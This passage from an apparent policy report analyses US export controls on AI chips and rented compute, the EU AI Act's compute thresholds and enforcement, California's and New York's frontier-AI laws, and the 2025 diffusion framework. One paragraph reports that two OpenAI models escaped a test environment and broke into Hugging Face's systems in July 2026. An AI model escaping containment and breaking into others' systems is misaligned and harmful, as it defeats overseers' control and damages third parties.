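The Commerce Department does not appear to have issued a final rule by December 2026. In June 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Gottheimer complained that China could evade the controls by "simply renting what they can't buy". The bill would also be a weak visibility measure, and its sponsors would have had less reason to propose it if cloud companies were already filing mandatory reports.

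The two halves of the 2024 proposal now have different prospects. When President Trump revoked the 2023 order, he removed the instruction to collect reports on AI training but left his own 2021 order in place. The department could still finish the customer checks and the special measures under the 2021 order, though probably not quickly, because both the cloud industry and the technology have changed a good deal since the comment period closed in April 2024.

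### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress meanwhile considered giving BIS explicit power over rented computing. The *Remote Access Security Act* would add remote access to the activities that the Commerce Department can control under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use, over a network, of an item under US jurisdiction that is in a different location from the user. The definition applies only if the Secretary determines the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, but it is not limited to AI chips or to China.

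Before anyone needed a license under the bill, the department would have to write a rule and keep two congressional committees informed about the risk it addressed, how it would work and how it might affect the economy. The committees could not veto the rule. The definition also covers negligent access, but the bill would not make it easier to convict anyone of a crime.

The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*. Senator David McCormick had introduced a Senate version in December 2025, according to wtfvote.us' *Remote Access Security Act*. Both bills went to the Senate Banking Committee, and PolicySoup's tracker, *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*, also lists the House bill there.

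The remote access legislation may yet become law through the annual defense bill. Prokerala's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reports that Senator Jim Banks said in early December that the defense bill contained his own export-control legislation and that of McCormick and two other senators. Banks did not say which of McCormick's bills he meant. The three bills that Senate Banking chair Tim Scott cleared on December 3 concern chip location, chip sales and chipmaking equipment, so it is uncertain whether the defense bill covers remote access.

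### The license for data centers that serve Chinese companies

BIS did not wait for the new law. On November 19, 2026, it published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect the same day. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. BIS's press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the writing of the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.)

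The rule mostly keeps the old opinions on renting computing power and controls the chips instead. Exporters now need a license if they know that an advanced AI chip will go into a data center that provides a "significant" volume of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China, or to their subsidiaries. The same applies to anyone who sends such a chip from one foreign country to another or transfers it within a foreign country.

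The license requirement also applies if a data center's customers change. Suppose a data center in Malaysia bought H100s for local customers and later rents many of them to a Chinese company. The operator needs a license even though the chips haven't moved, and even if it was not a party to the original export. Morrison Foerster adds that a seller cannot avoid the requirement by building the chips into a foreign-made product, since the usual exemption for products with little American content does not apply.

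"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s,

or about 2,400 of the older A100s. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s and together come to about 32 million, nearly three times the limit. At the 40 percent utilization assumed earlier, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The rule therefore covers far smaller users than the reporting duties of the 2023 order, and it affects companies that run finished models or conduct many small experiments as well as those that train the largest ones.

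Dividing the chips among several buildings does not avoid the limit if the buildings are "linked data centers", which share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system. It is less clear whose use counts toward the limit. Morrison Foerster describes a total for all of a data center's customers from the listed countries, so ten Chinese companies with 100 H100s each would exceed it together. Wiley describes computing power provided to "an entity", which would mean that none of the ten exceeds it. A Chinese company might also rent 700 H100s from each of three unconnected operators. It could hardly train one large model across them, because training depends on fast links between chips, but it could run finished models on all 2,100.

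BIS will review license applications case by case, so it can approve some of this business. It also exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts on social media, because it considered them less of a threat. The exemption may be valuable to China's large internet companies. Compliance will be hard to check, since a cluster that ranks videos can also be used to train a language model.

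Data centers that were already providing this much computing power must obtain a license, not merely apply for one, within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Their compliance therefore depends partly on how quickly BIS processes applications. Earlier deals may also lead to disputes. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable", which is understandable because BIS had told companies for years that renting was not an export.

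A large gap seems to remain, because BIS directed the rule at data centers abroad and a chip that never leaves the United States is not exported. A Chinese company can apparently still rent H100s in Virginia without anyone needing a license. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate such rentals, because it would cover access to a chip wherever the chip is.

### Licenses for five more countries

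A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data center's customers are. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to this list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also threatened import restrictions or a less favorable status under US export rules for governments that tolerate evasion.

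Buyers headquartered in the United States, or with an American parent company, do not need this license if the exporter reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. BIS justifies the difference by citing the risk of diversion. But the exclusion also gives American companies a commercial advantage and changes who gets chips, so this part of the rule looks more like allocation. The exclusion does not cover renting to Chinese companies, so an American operator in Malaysia still needs a license to do that above the 12 million limit.

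Malaysia has a lot at stake because it has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021. Its government responded within days that data centers must comply with the American rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), although analysts warned that closer scrutiny could slow the industry's growth.

The rule also formally repeals the diffusion framework. It sets new limits on how foundries can overcome the presumption about their customers' chips, and these limits depend on where a chip's designer is located or headquartered.

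### Information for the government or facts for a ban

The 2026 rule requires exporters, data centers and foreign foundries to carry out "robust due diligence", including checks for direct or indirect ownership by anyone in the listed countries. These requirements resemble the customer identification programs of 2024, and BIS also included customer checks in its January 2026 policy on H200 licenses. But the two cloud measures use the checks for different purposes.

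| | January 2024 proposal | November 2026 rule on remote access |
|---|---|---|
| Computing covered | Nearly all rented servers, storage and networks | Advanced AI chips, above 12 million TPP |
| Customers of concern | All foreign customers | Companies with headquarters or a parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country |
| What companies must find out | Identity and beneficial owners | Headquarters, ownership and, for the exemption, use |
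| What the government receives | Reports on checking programs and large training runs | License applications |
| Effect on an identified customer | None, unless a special measure applies | No service above the limit without a license |
| Status in December 2026 | Not final | In force |

Under the 2024 proposal, cloud companies would have collected information for the government to use. Under the 2026 rule, data centers collect much of the same information to decide whether they may serve a customer. The remote access license therefore counts as enforcement, in the sense of denying compute to a rival state. BIS stated this aim, writing that the restrictions would "undermine the ability" of these companies to train advanced models.

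The rule will still give BIS some new information. License applications should show which data center operators want to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The reports on American buyers in the five countries should show where many of the region's chips are going. BIS can use both to choose which sites to inspect.

How much BIS learns about Chinese customers depends on how many data centers apply for a remote access license. An operator that turns Chinese customers away to avoid the trouble has nothing to file, and one that stays just under 12 million TPP needs no license. The license also does not cover customers from other countries. If a French company rented 20,000 H100s to train a model, the data center would have to make sure that the company had no Chinese parent, but no one would have to report the training run to BIS.

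## Compute thresholds in European and US state law

A French company that trains a large model on rented chips files nothing with BIS, but it may have to notify the European Commission. The European Union's AI Act and state laws in California and New York made reporting on large AI models a legal duty, as the revoked US order of 2023 was meant to do. These laws are the best evidence against the view that governments neglected visibility. All three use compute to determine which developers must report, but they require much less information about the compute itself, such as where the chips are, who owns them and who else uses them.

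### The European presumption at 10<sup>25</sup> operations

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models that could cause large-scale harm across the EU. Under the consolidated text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes a model has these capabilities once its training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations in total, a tenth of the general threshold in the 2023 US order. At the 40 percent utilization assumed earlier, 20,000 H100s would reach the EU threshold in about 15 days.

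The act provides for cases where the presumption is wrong in either direction. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider (the company that puts the model on the market) may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can reject that argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. After six months, a provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation if there are new reasons.

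In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) used a lower figure, 10<sup>23</sup> operations, as a sign that a model is general-purpose, provided it can generate text, speech, images or video. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models that probably exceeded this figure. Providers of general-purpose models must keep documentation, but they must notify the Commission only if a model also meets the conditions for systemic risk.

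A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model reaches the higher threshold or after it becomes known that the model will. Developers plan their largest runs well ahead, so they should usually know before the model reaches the threshold. If a company decided to start training immediately on 20,000 H100s, its notice would be due on day 14, about a day before the run crossed the threshold. With 100,000 H100s, the run would cross in three days, and the notice could arrive 11 days later.

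The more serious weakness is that the act's definition leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, calls this a structural gap, because a company could argue that it owes the Commission nothing for a powerful model it has not released. Providers must assess risks that stem from a model's development as well as its sale, so the Commission can look back at how a company built a model it later released, but this does not help with a model that never leaves the company.

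### What the Commission can find out

Providers of all general-purpose models except some open-source ones without systemic risk must keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the documentation must include the number of operations used in training, the training time and the model's energy consumption. Compute is thus part of what providers report as well as the trigger for reporting.

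An official can roughly estimate the size of a provider's cluster from the reported compute and training time. If a provider reports 10<sup>26</sup> operations over 146 days, its chips together averaged about 8 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. That rate matches 20,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization, or 10,000 chips that are twice as fast at the same utilization. The calculation doesn't show where the cluster is or who owns it.

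Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The public sees much less than the AI Office. Each provider must publish a summary of its training data, and the AI Accountability Lab looked for these summaries in August 2026. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports the lab's findings, which included only one summary from a Chinese provider, MiniMax.

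The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and require providers to reduce risks. In serious cases it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026).

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission, when evaluating a model, ask for its source code and weights and for access to the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission can demand as much access as the provider's own employees have and require the provider to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. If it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the act, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

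With these powers, the Commission would restrict the sale of a model, not its developer's supply of compute, so a company that had to withdraw one model could go on training the next on the same chips. The notification and documentation duties therefore count as visibility, and the power to withdraw a model counts as enforcement of AI law by ordinary means.

The AI Office began using its powers quickly. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, and asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions. Huxiu reports more than 30 recipients. The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents, including how many there were and where they affected the EU.

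It is less clear whether the AI Office can check the answers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people, about one for each provider that received a request. The office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts and has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Signatories of an open letter described by Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, complained that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as those about compute use.

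In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The episode shows how much the Commission depends on what companies choose to tell it, but it is weak evidence about how the system works now, because the Commission did not yet have its enforcement powers.

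### How many models qualify

The act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. As of December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published the list or the number of notifications, so the only available figures are outside estimates.

Epoch AI identified 33 publicly known models, most of them released by mid-2025, that probably took at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. It could not rule out another 22. The count is worldwide, so it may include models not offered in the EU. Epoch AI counted all variants built on one large training run as a single model.

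Epoch AI rated only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. Where developers disclosed too little, it often inferred compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, for example, is 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so an error of a factor of 2.2 could mean the true figure is below the threshold. Only the Commission can reliably tell which companies should have notified it, because it can demand the actual figures.

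The number of qualifying models is growing fast. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens more to cross the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, which it can do without a new law, but it had not committed to doing so. A higher threshold would let a small staff concentrate on the most capable models. However, officials would no longer hear automatically about models just below it, and could designate a dangerous one only if they learned of it some other way.

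### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed that September, uses the higher American threshold. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total, which avoids the ambiguity over separate training runs in BIS's 2024 proposal.

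All frontier developers must publish a short report with each new model that lists the model's intended uses, supported languages and any restrictions on use. Most of the other duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. With each new model, large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

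SB 53 covers companies' internal use of their own models, which the European rules may miss. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use. The state can therefore learn about the dangers of a model that nobody outside the company has used. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act also regulates both development and deployment, according to Huxiu.

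SB 53 does not require developers to disclose how much compute they used to train a model. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a large enough training run, but it does not have to tell California that the run has begun, so the state has to rely on the company to apply the threshold correctly. Legislators seem to have anticipated this problem, because from 2027 the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and consider whether outsiders can verify who meets them.

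SB 53 also leaves the quality of the disclosures largely to the companies. According to the California Assembly's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for them. A large developer faces a penalty if it breaks its own published plan, which might encourage cautious developers to promise less. Smaller frontier developers must also publish reports and disclose incidents, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers. The state keeps incident reports and internal-use summaries out of public records and will publish only anonymized totals on incidents.

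New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for their largest models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments replaced the spending test with a revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent. Large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report incidents to the state, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

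| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| Revenue test | None | Over $500 million for most duties | Over $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
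| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Duties begin | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

One violation in California would cost a company with $500 million in revenue at most 0.2 percent of that revenue. The largest AI developers would hardly notice such a sum, so the state penalties probably matter mostly because of the bad publicity they bring.

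Federal politicians have tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws his administration considered too burdensome. His executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Congress does not appear to have overridden either statute by December 2026. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports.

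### Data centers that report their electricity

The EU also collects information about data centers, but for the purpose of energy efficiency. Its Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, requires owners and operators of data centers whose computing equipment can draw at least 500 kilowatts to report once a year. Sites that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt. The first reports were due in September 2024.

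At 1.25 kilowatts per H100, the threshold is about 400 chips, or fewer if storage and networking equipment is included. The directive therefore covers much smaller clusters than the 2023 US order did. Operators report the site's location, owner, floor area and installed power, its use of electricity, water and renewable energy, the heat they reuse, and the volume of data they handle. The EU publishes totals and keeps the figures for individual sites confidential.

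An energy regulator can learn from these reports where the large data centers are and how fast their consumption is growing, but not which of them train AI, because a bank's data center and an AI cluster can draw the same power. Operators also report a measure of server capacity, but it comes from performance tests designed for ordinary servers and is a poor guide to AI chips. Operators do not have to list their chips or name the customers who use them.

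An observer could infer little about training from a site's electricity use, even knowing that the site contained only H100s. A training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations takes about 7 million chip-hours, or roughly 8.8 gigawatt-hours of electricity before cooling. A cluster of 20,000 H100s running all year uses about 219 gigawatt-hours. That is enough for about 25 such runs, but the cluster could have used the same electricity to answer chatbot users' questions.

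The AI Office can find out how many operations and how much energy a model took to train, while the European energy database records how much electricity each site used. Neither system requires a company to report which site trained which model. Matching the two sets of records would also work only for models trained in Europe, which has far less AI computing power than the United States.

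## The 2025 diffusion framework and its country tiers

Under the European and state laws, no government receives a count of the AI chips in each data center. BIS would have received one for many of the largest data centers outside China under the diffusion framework, which it issued a week before President Biden left office. The count was a condition within a larger policy, in which BIS for the first time set a numerical limit on how much American AI computing power most countries could buy.

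The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) took effect as an interim final rule on January 13, 2025. Companies had until May 15 to comply, and another eight months to meet the strictest security standards. BIS attributed the delay to the rule's worldwide reach and a legal duty to make its rules "transparent, predictable, and timely". The agency had refused a similar delay in October 2022 because Chinese buyers would have used it to stockpile. The 2025 delay gave the next administration almost four months to reconsider the framework, which it dropped two days before companies had to comply.

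### Three groups of countries

The framework required a license to export the most powerful AI chips, those the 2023 rule had restricted most tightly, such as the H100, anywhere in the world. Until then, a buyer in Poland or India had not needed a license unless it had a Chinese parent. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed the requirement to different degrees, depending on where the buyer was and where its ultimate parent had its headquarters. The operative text, archived as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), creates three groups, which commentators called tiers. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* counts about 120 countries subject to caps.

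| Group | Members | Terms for an ordinary buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan | No license, if the buyer signs a certification |
| Middle tier | About 120 countries, including Brazil, India, Israel, Malaysia, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Singapore | License, with approval presumed up to a national cap and a policy of denial above it |
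| Embargoed countries | Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | License, with denial presumed |

Licensing depended as much on where a company was headquartered as on where its data center was located. A Saudi company building a data center in Germany still needed a license, and BIS would presume denial for a Chinese company's subsidiary there.

Each allied buyer also had to certify in writing that it would not pass the chips to companies from outside the allied group, or rent them to such companies for training the largest models. BIS would see the certification only if the buyer received 253 million TPP or more, about 16,000 H100s.

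### What a middle-tier country could buy

Malaysia is a useful example because it was attracting a lot of data center investment. Like every other middle-tier country, it had a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. With the H100's TPP of 15,832, that is

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s.

The cap was a running total, so if Malaysian buyers had obtained licenses for 20,000 H100s in 2025, they would have had about 29,900 left for the next two years. Chips that arrived before 2025 did not count. Because BIS set the cap in TPP rather than the number of chips, a newer chip twice as fast as the H100 would have used up twice as much of it.

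At the rates used earlier, 49,900 H100s draw about 62 megawatts and could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 59 days. This was a generous amount for a country that wanted chips for its own hospitals, banks and universities, but too few for one that hoped to host data centers for much of Asia.

If the Malaysian government had given Washington assurances about security and diversion, BIS could have raised Malaysia's cap by up to 100 percent, to about 99,800 H100s. The rule included a list of countries that had given such assurances, but it listed no countries when BIS published the rule.

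Small orders offered another way around the cap. A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license, and BIS counted only licensed chips toward the cap. The per-buyer limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a buyer could not get a larger allowance by setting up subsidiaries. But a smuggler with ten shell companies that had no visible connection could have ordered 17,000 H100s a year. BIS asked for a copy of each buyer's certification and for advance notice of any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s.

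The framework offered a much larger allowance to validated end users, which are data center operators that BIS approves in advance to receive chips without a license for each shipment. BIS had created this status for data centers in October 2024, and the framework divided it into two types. A "national" validated end user was approved for one country, and its allowance grew every quarter until 2027.

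| Chips for Malaysia | Limit in TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| National cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| National cap with full government assurances | 1.58 billion | 99,800 |
| One national validated end user, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same operator, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| The same operator, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
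| The same operator, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

By 2027, a single approved operator in Malaysia could have held more than six times as much computing power as all the country's ordinary buyers combined could have licensed. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* that an approved operator's chips did not count toward the national cap. Three approved operators could have brought in 960,000 H100s. The framework therefore set no fixed limit on a country's computing power, and the cap mainly gave large operators a reason to seek approval.

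Approval was hard to get. An applicant had to list its current and potential customers and show that it could prove its chips had stayed in the country, for example with the timed messages that the Chip Security Act would also allow. A company from a middle-tier country also seems to have needed an arrangement between its government and Washington, though the text requires this in one passage and states in another only that BIS "may" seek assurances.

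### The shares that American cloud companies had to keep at home

Companies from the United States and the allied countries could apply to become "universal" validated end users, and BIS promised to decide complete applications within 30 days where appropriate. One approval covered data centers anywhere outside Macau and the embargoed countries, but the company had to give 180 days' notice before it shipped chips to a data center in a new location.

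These companies had no limit in TPP. They had to observe limits on the share of their total AI computing power, counting that of parents and subsidiaries:

- at most 25 percent in middle-tier countries together;
- at most 7 percent in any one middle-tier country;
- for American companies, at most 50 percent outside the United States.

An American company with a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have put up to 250,000 in middle-tier countries, but no more than 70,000 in any one of them, such as Malaysia, so it would have needed at least four of these countries to use the whole allowance.

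Percentage limits favored the largest companies. To put 100,000 H100s in Malaysia, a company needed about 1.43 million worldwide. An American cloud company with 200,000 H100s could have placed only 14,000 there, while a Malaysian operator with national approval could eventually have had 320,000. A company could also raise its allowance by expanding at home, since every 100 chips it added in Texas allowed it about seven more in Malaysia, provided it was below the other limits.

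### The control on model weights

The framework also placed model weights under export control for the first time, since anyone who has the weights does not need the chips that trained the model. The control covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Exporters needed a license to send such weights to any country, and BIS would review applications with a presumption of denial if the recipient was headquartered outside the allied group.

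The control did not apply to published weights, and its threshold could rise as published models improved. BIS exempted any model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks. If someone had published a model as good as one that takes 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, closed models trained with fewer operations than that would no longer have needed a license, since there is little point in guarding a model when anyone can download an equivalent. Developers could judge for themselves whether a model was exempt or ask BIS to confirm it.

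BIS also covered foreign models by extending the foreign direct product rule to weights, treating a data center as a factory and the weights as its product. A French developer that trained a large enough model in Paris on Nvidia chips would have needed American permission to send the weights to a Brazilian company. An American developer could have stored its weights in its own data center in Brazil if the site met the security standards, and Brazilian customers could have kept using the model over the internet.

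The weight control also affected rented chips. BIS told cloud companies to treat a request to train a model this large as a warning sign if the customer was from outside the allied group, because the customer would probably want to transfer the weights to its own country. The cloud company was supposed to ask about the customer's plans and apply for a license if necessary. This would have covered a Chinese company renting H100s in Virginia, which the November 2026 rule on remote access apparently does not.

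Validated end users faced stricter terms. They needed BIS's permission to train a controlled model in a middle-tier country or for a customer from outside the allied group. Without permission, they could fine-tune one with up to a quarter of the operations used in its original training. For a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the limit was 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, more than twice the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. BIS did not restrict running finished models.

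### Quotas, reports and penalties in one rule

The framework mainly dealt with allocation, setting how much computing power each country and company could have. But its terms for validated end users also gave BIS extensive visibility. Every February and August, these users would have reported how many controlled chips they had bought, moved and installed at each facility, and how many they had lost, damaged or resold. National operators would also have reported their customers twice a year. The terms let BIS inspect records and buildings, and required operators to keep the records for five years.

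Companies that sold less powerful chips to China under the 25-day notice procedure now also had to state whether the chips would go into a cluster, how much computing power the finished cluster would have, and whether outsiders would use it through a cloud service.

Under the framework, BIS could have learned where a large share of the world's AI chips were and who rented many of them, but no one would have had to report individual training runs. The European AI Office, by contrast, can find out how a model was trained but not where.

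The security conditions also produced information, since accredited outside assessors had to certify each operator's compliance every year and operators had to report stolen chips or signs of tampering within 30 days. Server rooms could not have windows, and each site needed either guards patrolling at all hours or an alarm system with a 15-minute response. Operators had to store controlled weights on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave through any connection that reached them. If someone could extract the weights through a connection within six months, the operator could allow access only through a narrow, reviewed interface. For one terabyte of weights, that threshold is about 63 kilobytes per second, which is slower than an old home broadband line.

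The presumption of denial for Chinese buyers continued the existing chip ban and so counts as enforcement. Unusually, the framework also used control over compute to make companies obey rules about AI. Validated end users had to ensure that nobody used their American chips for censorship, unlawful surveillance or abusive genetic collection, and to respect the limits on training. An operator that broke these terms could lose its approval and therefore its supply of chips. BIS would have struggled to detect such misuse, because its reports covered chips and customers but not how customers used the chips.

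### The case for the framework

BIS justified the framework mainly by the danger of advanced AI. It cited a 2024 assessment by American intelligence agencies that AI models could support military operations and cyberattacks, help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, and assist mass surveillance. It also expected great benefits from AI "in the hands of validated entities operating under secure conditions". These reasons explain why BIS wanted to know who ran the largest clusters, but not why it would have capped Portugal's access to chips and left Spain's unlimited.

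Diversion is a better reason for the caps. Exporters can seldom be sure where a chip will end up, and limiting how many chips a country receives also limits how many can be diverted from it. Under the framework, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed would have needed approval to keep buying chips by the tens of thousands, and approval would have required regular chip counts and customer lists for BIS. Investigators might then have learned within months what Nvidia was still trying to establish with an audit in late 2025.

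The AI developer Anthropic supported the framework in April 2025 on these grounds. It asked BIS to lower the limit for small orders, which it thought smugglers could exploit, and called for more money for BIS's inspectors. Nvidia answered that stories of elaborate smuggling were "tall tales". Both companies had a commercial interest, since Anthropic competes with foreign developers for chips and Nvidia sells them. The facts have supported Anthropic's position more than Nvidia's, as Jensen Huang's later testimony to the Senate suggests.

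The limits on American cloud companies had a different purpose, which was to keep AI training from moving abroad. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, compared it to the manufacture of chips and batteries, which had already left and which the government was paying heavily to bring back. Gulf states in particular could offer cheap energy, quick permits and plenty of capital. If American companies built their largest clusters there, foreign governments could seize the hardware, steal the weights or threaten to cut off the electricity. The 50 percent rule would have limited how much these companies could build abroad, but they were building mostly at home anyway, so it might have changed little before 2027.

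Supporters also valued the framework as leverage. An operator that wanted hundreds of thousands of chips had to accept American security standards and remove its dependence on Chinese AI chips and certain Chinese network equipment. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, endorsed the security standards in February 2025 but urged the new administration to drop the caps. The standards might not have survived without the caps, because few companies would agree to windowless server rooms and twice-yearly reports if they could buy as many chips as they liked. However, BIS could have attached the same conditions to ordinary licenses without announcing a cap for each country, which would have caused much less offense.

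### The case against it

Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were in the middle tier. On the day BIS released the framework, the European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič objected that it divided the EU and said that Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Although goods move freely within the EU, a German company would have needed an American license to transfer H100s to a Polish one.

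The quantities were less of a problem. Together the seventeen countries could have licensed about 850,000 H100s, not counting small orders and validated operators' chips, and few of them had plans on that scale. Poland, a NATO member that had spent heavily on American weapons, mostly objected to its tier. The uniform cap also made little sense, because it gave India, with more than 1.4 billion people, the same quota as Malta, with about half a million, and did not let either country trade any of its quota.

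The argument with the most industry support was that the framework would hand foreign markets to China. Ken Glueck, an executive at the cloud company Oracle, predicted this a week before the rule appeared, and Smith compared the situation to Huawei's earlier success in mobile networks. Gayed (2026) argues in an investment newsletter, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, that the caps drove allied governments to negotiate with suppliers outside the United States.

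For the years the caps covered, this argument is weak because China had few chips to sell. Huawei's output in 2025, at most 200,000 AI chips by Kessler's estimate, was less than Chinese customers alone wanted. The caps of 120 countries add up to about six million H100s. Even if small countries left most of this unused, Huawei could not have filled much of the gap for the large ones. The longer-term worry is more reasonable, because a government that learns in 2025 that Washington may ration its chips has a reason to consider a second supplier for 2030, even if it never reaches the cap.

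Nvidia complained about the paperwork, calling the framework a regulatory "morass" of more than 200 pages. License applicants would have had to submit a purchase order and calculate the total TPP of each shipment, and most licenses would have lasted one year instead of four. BIS could reply that it had exempted allied buyers and small orders, and that one universal approval would have replaced many separate licenses for a company like Microsoft. Smaller exporters and buyers in the middle tier would still have faced a real burden.

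The strain on BIS might have been worse. It would have had to track a running total for each of about 120 countries, check the ultimate parents of thousands of buyers and inspect validated data centers on several continents. It was already failing to follow up on some of its inspections in China. The framework's promised visibility depended on people reading the reports and visiting the sites.

Nobody can settle the debate from experience, because the caps never limited a sale. The argument from diversion has held up best. In November 2026 the administration that had scrapped the framework cited diversion as its reason for requiring licenses for Malaysia and four other former middle-tier countries. That supports closer scrutiny of a few countries with large data center industries, but it does little to support a cap on Portugal.

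### An announcement in place of a repeal

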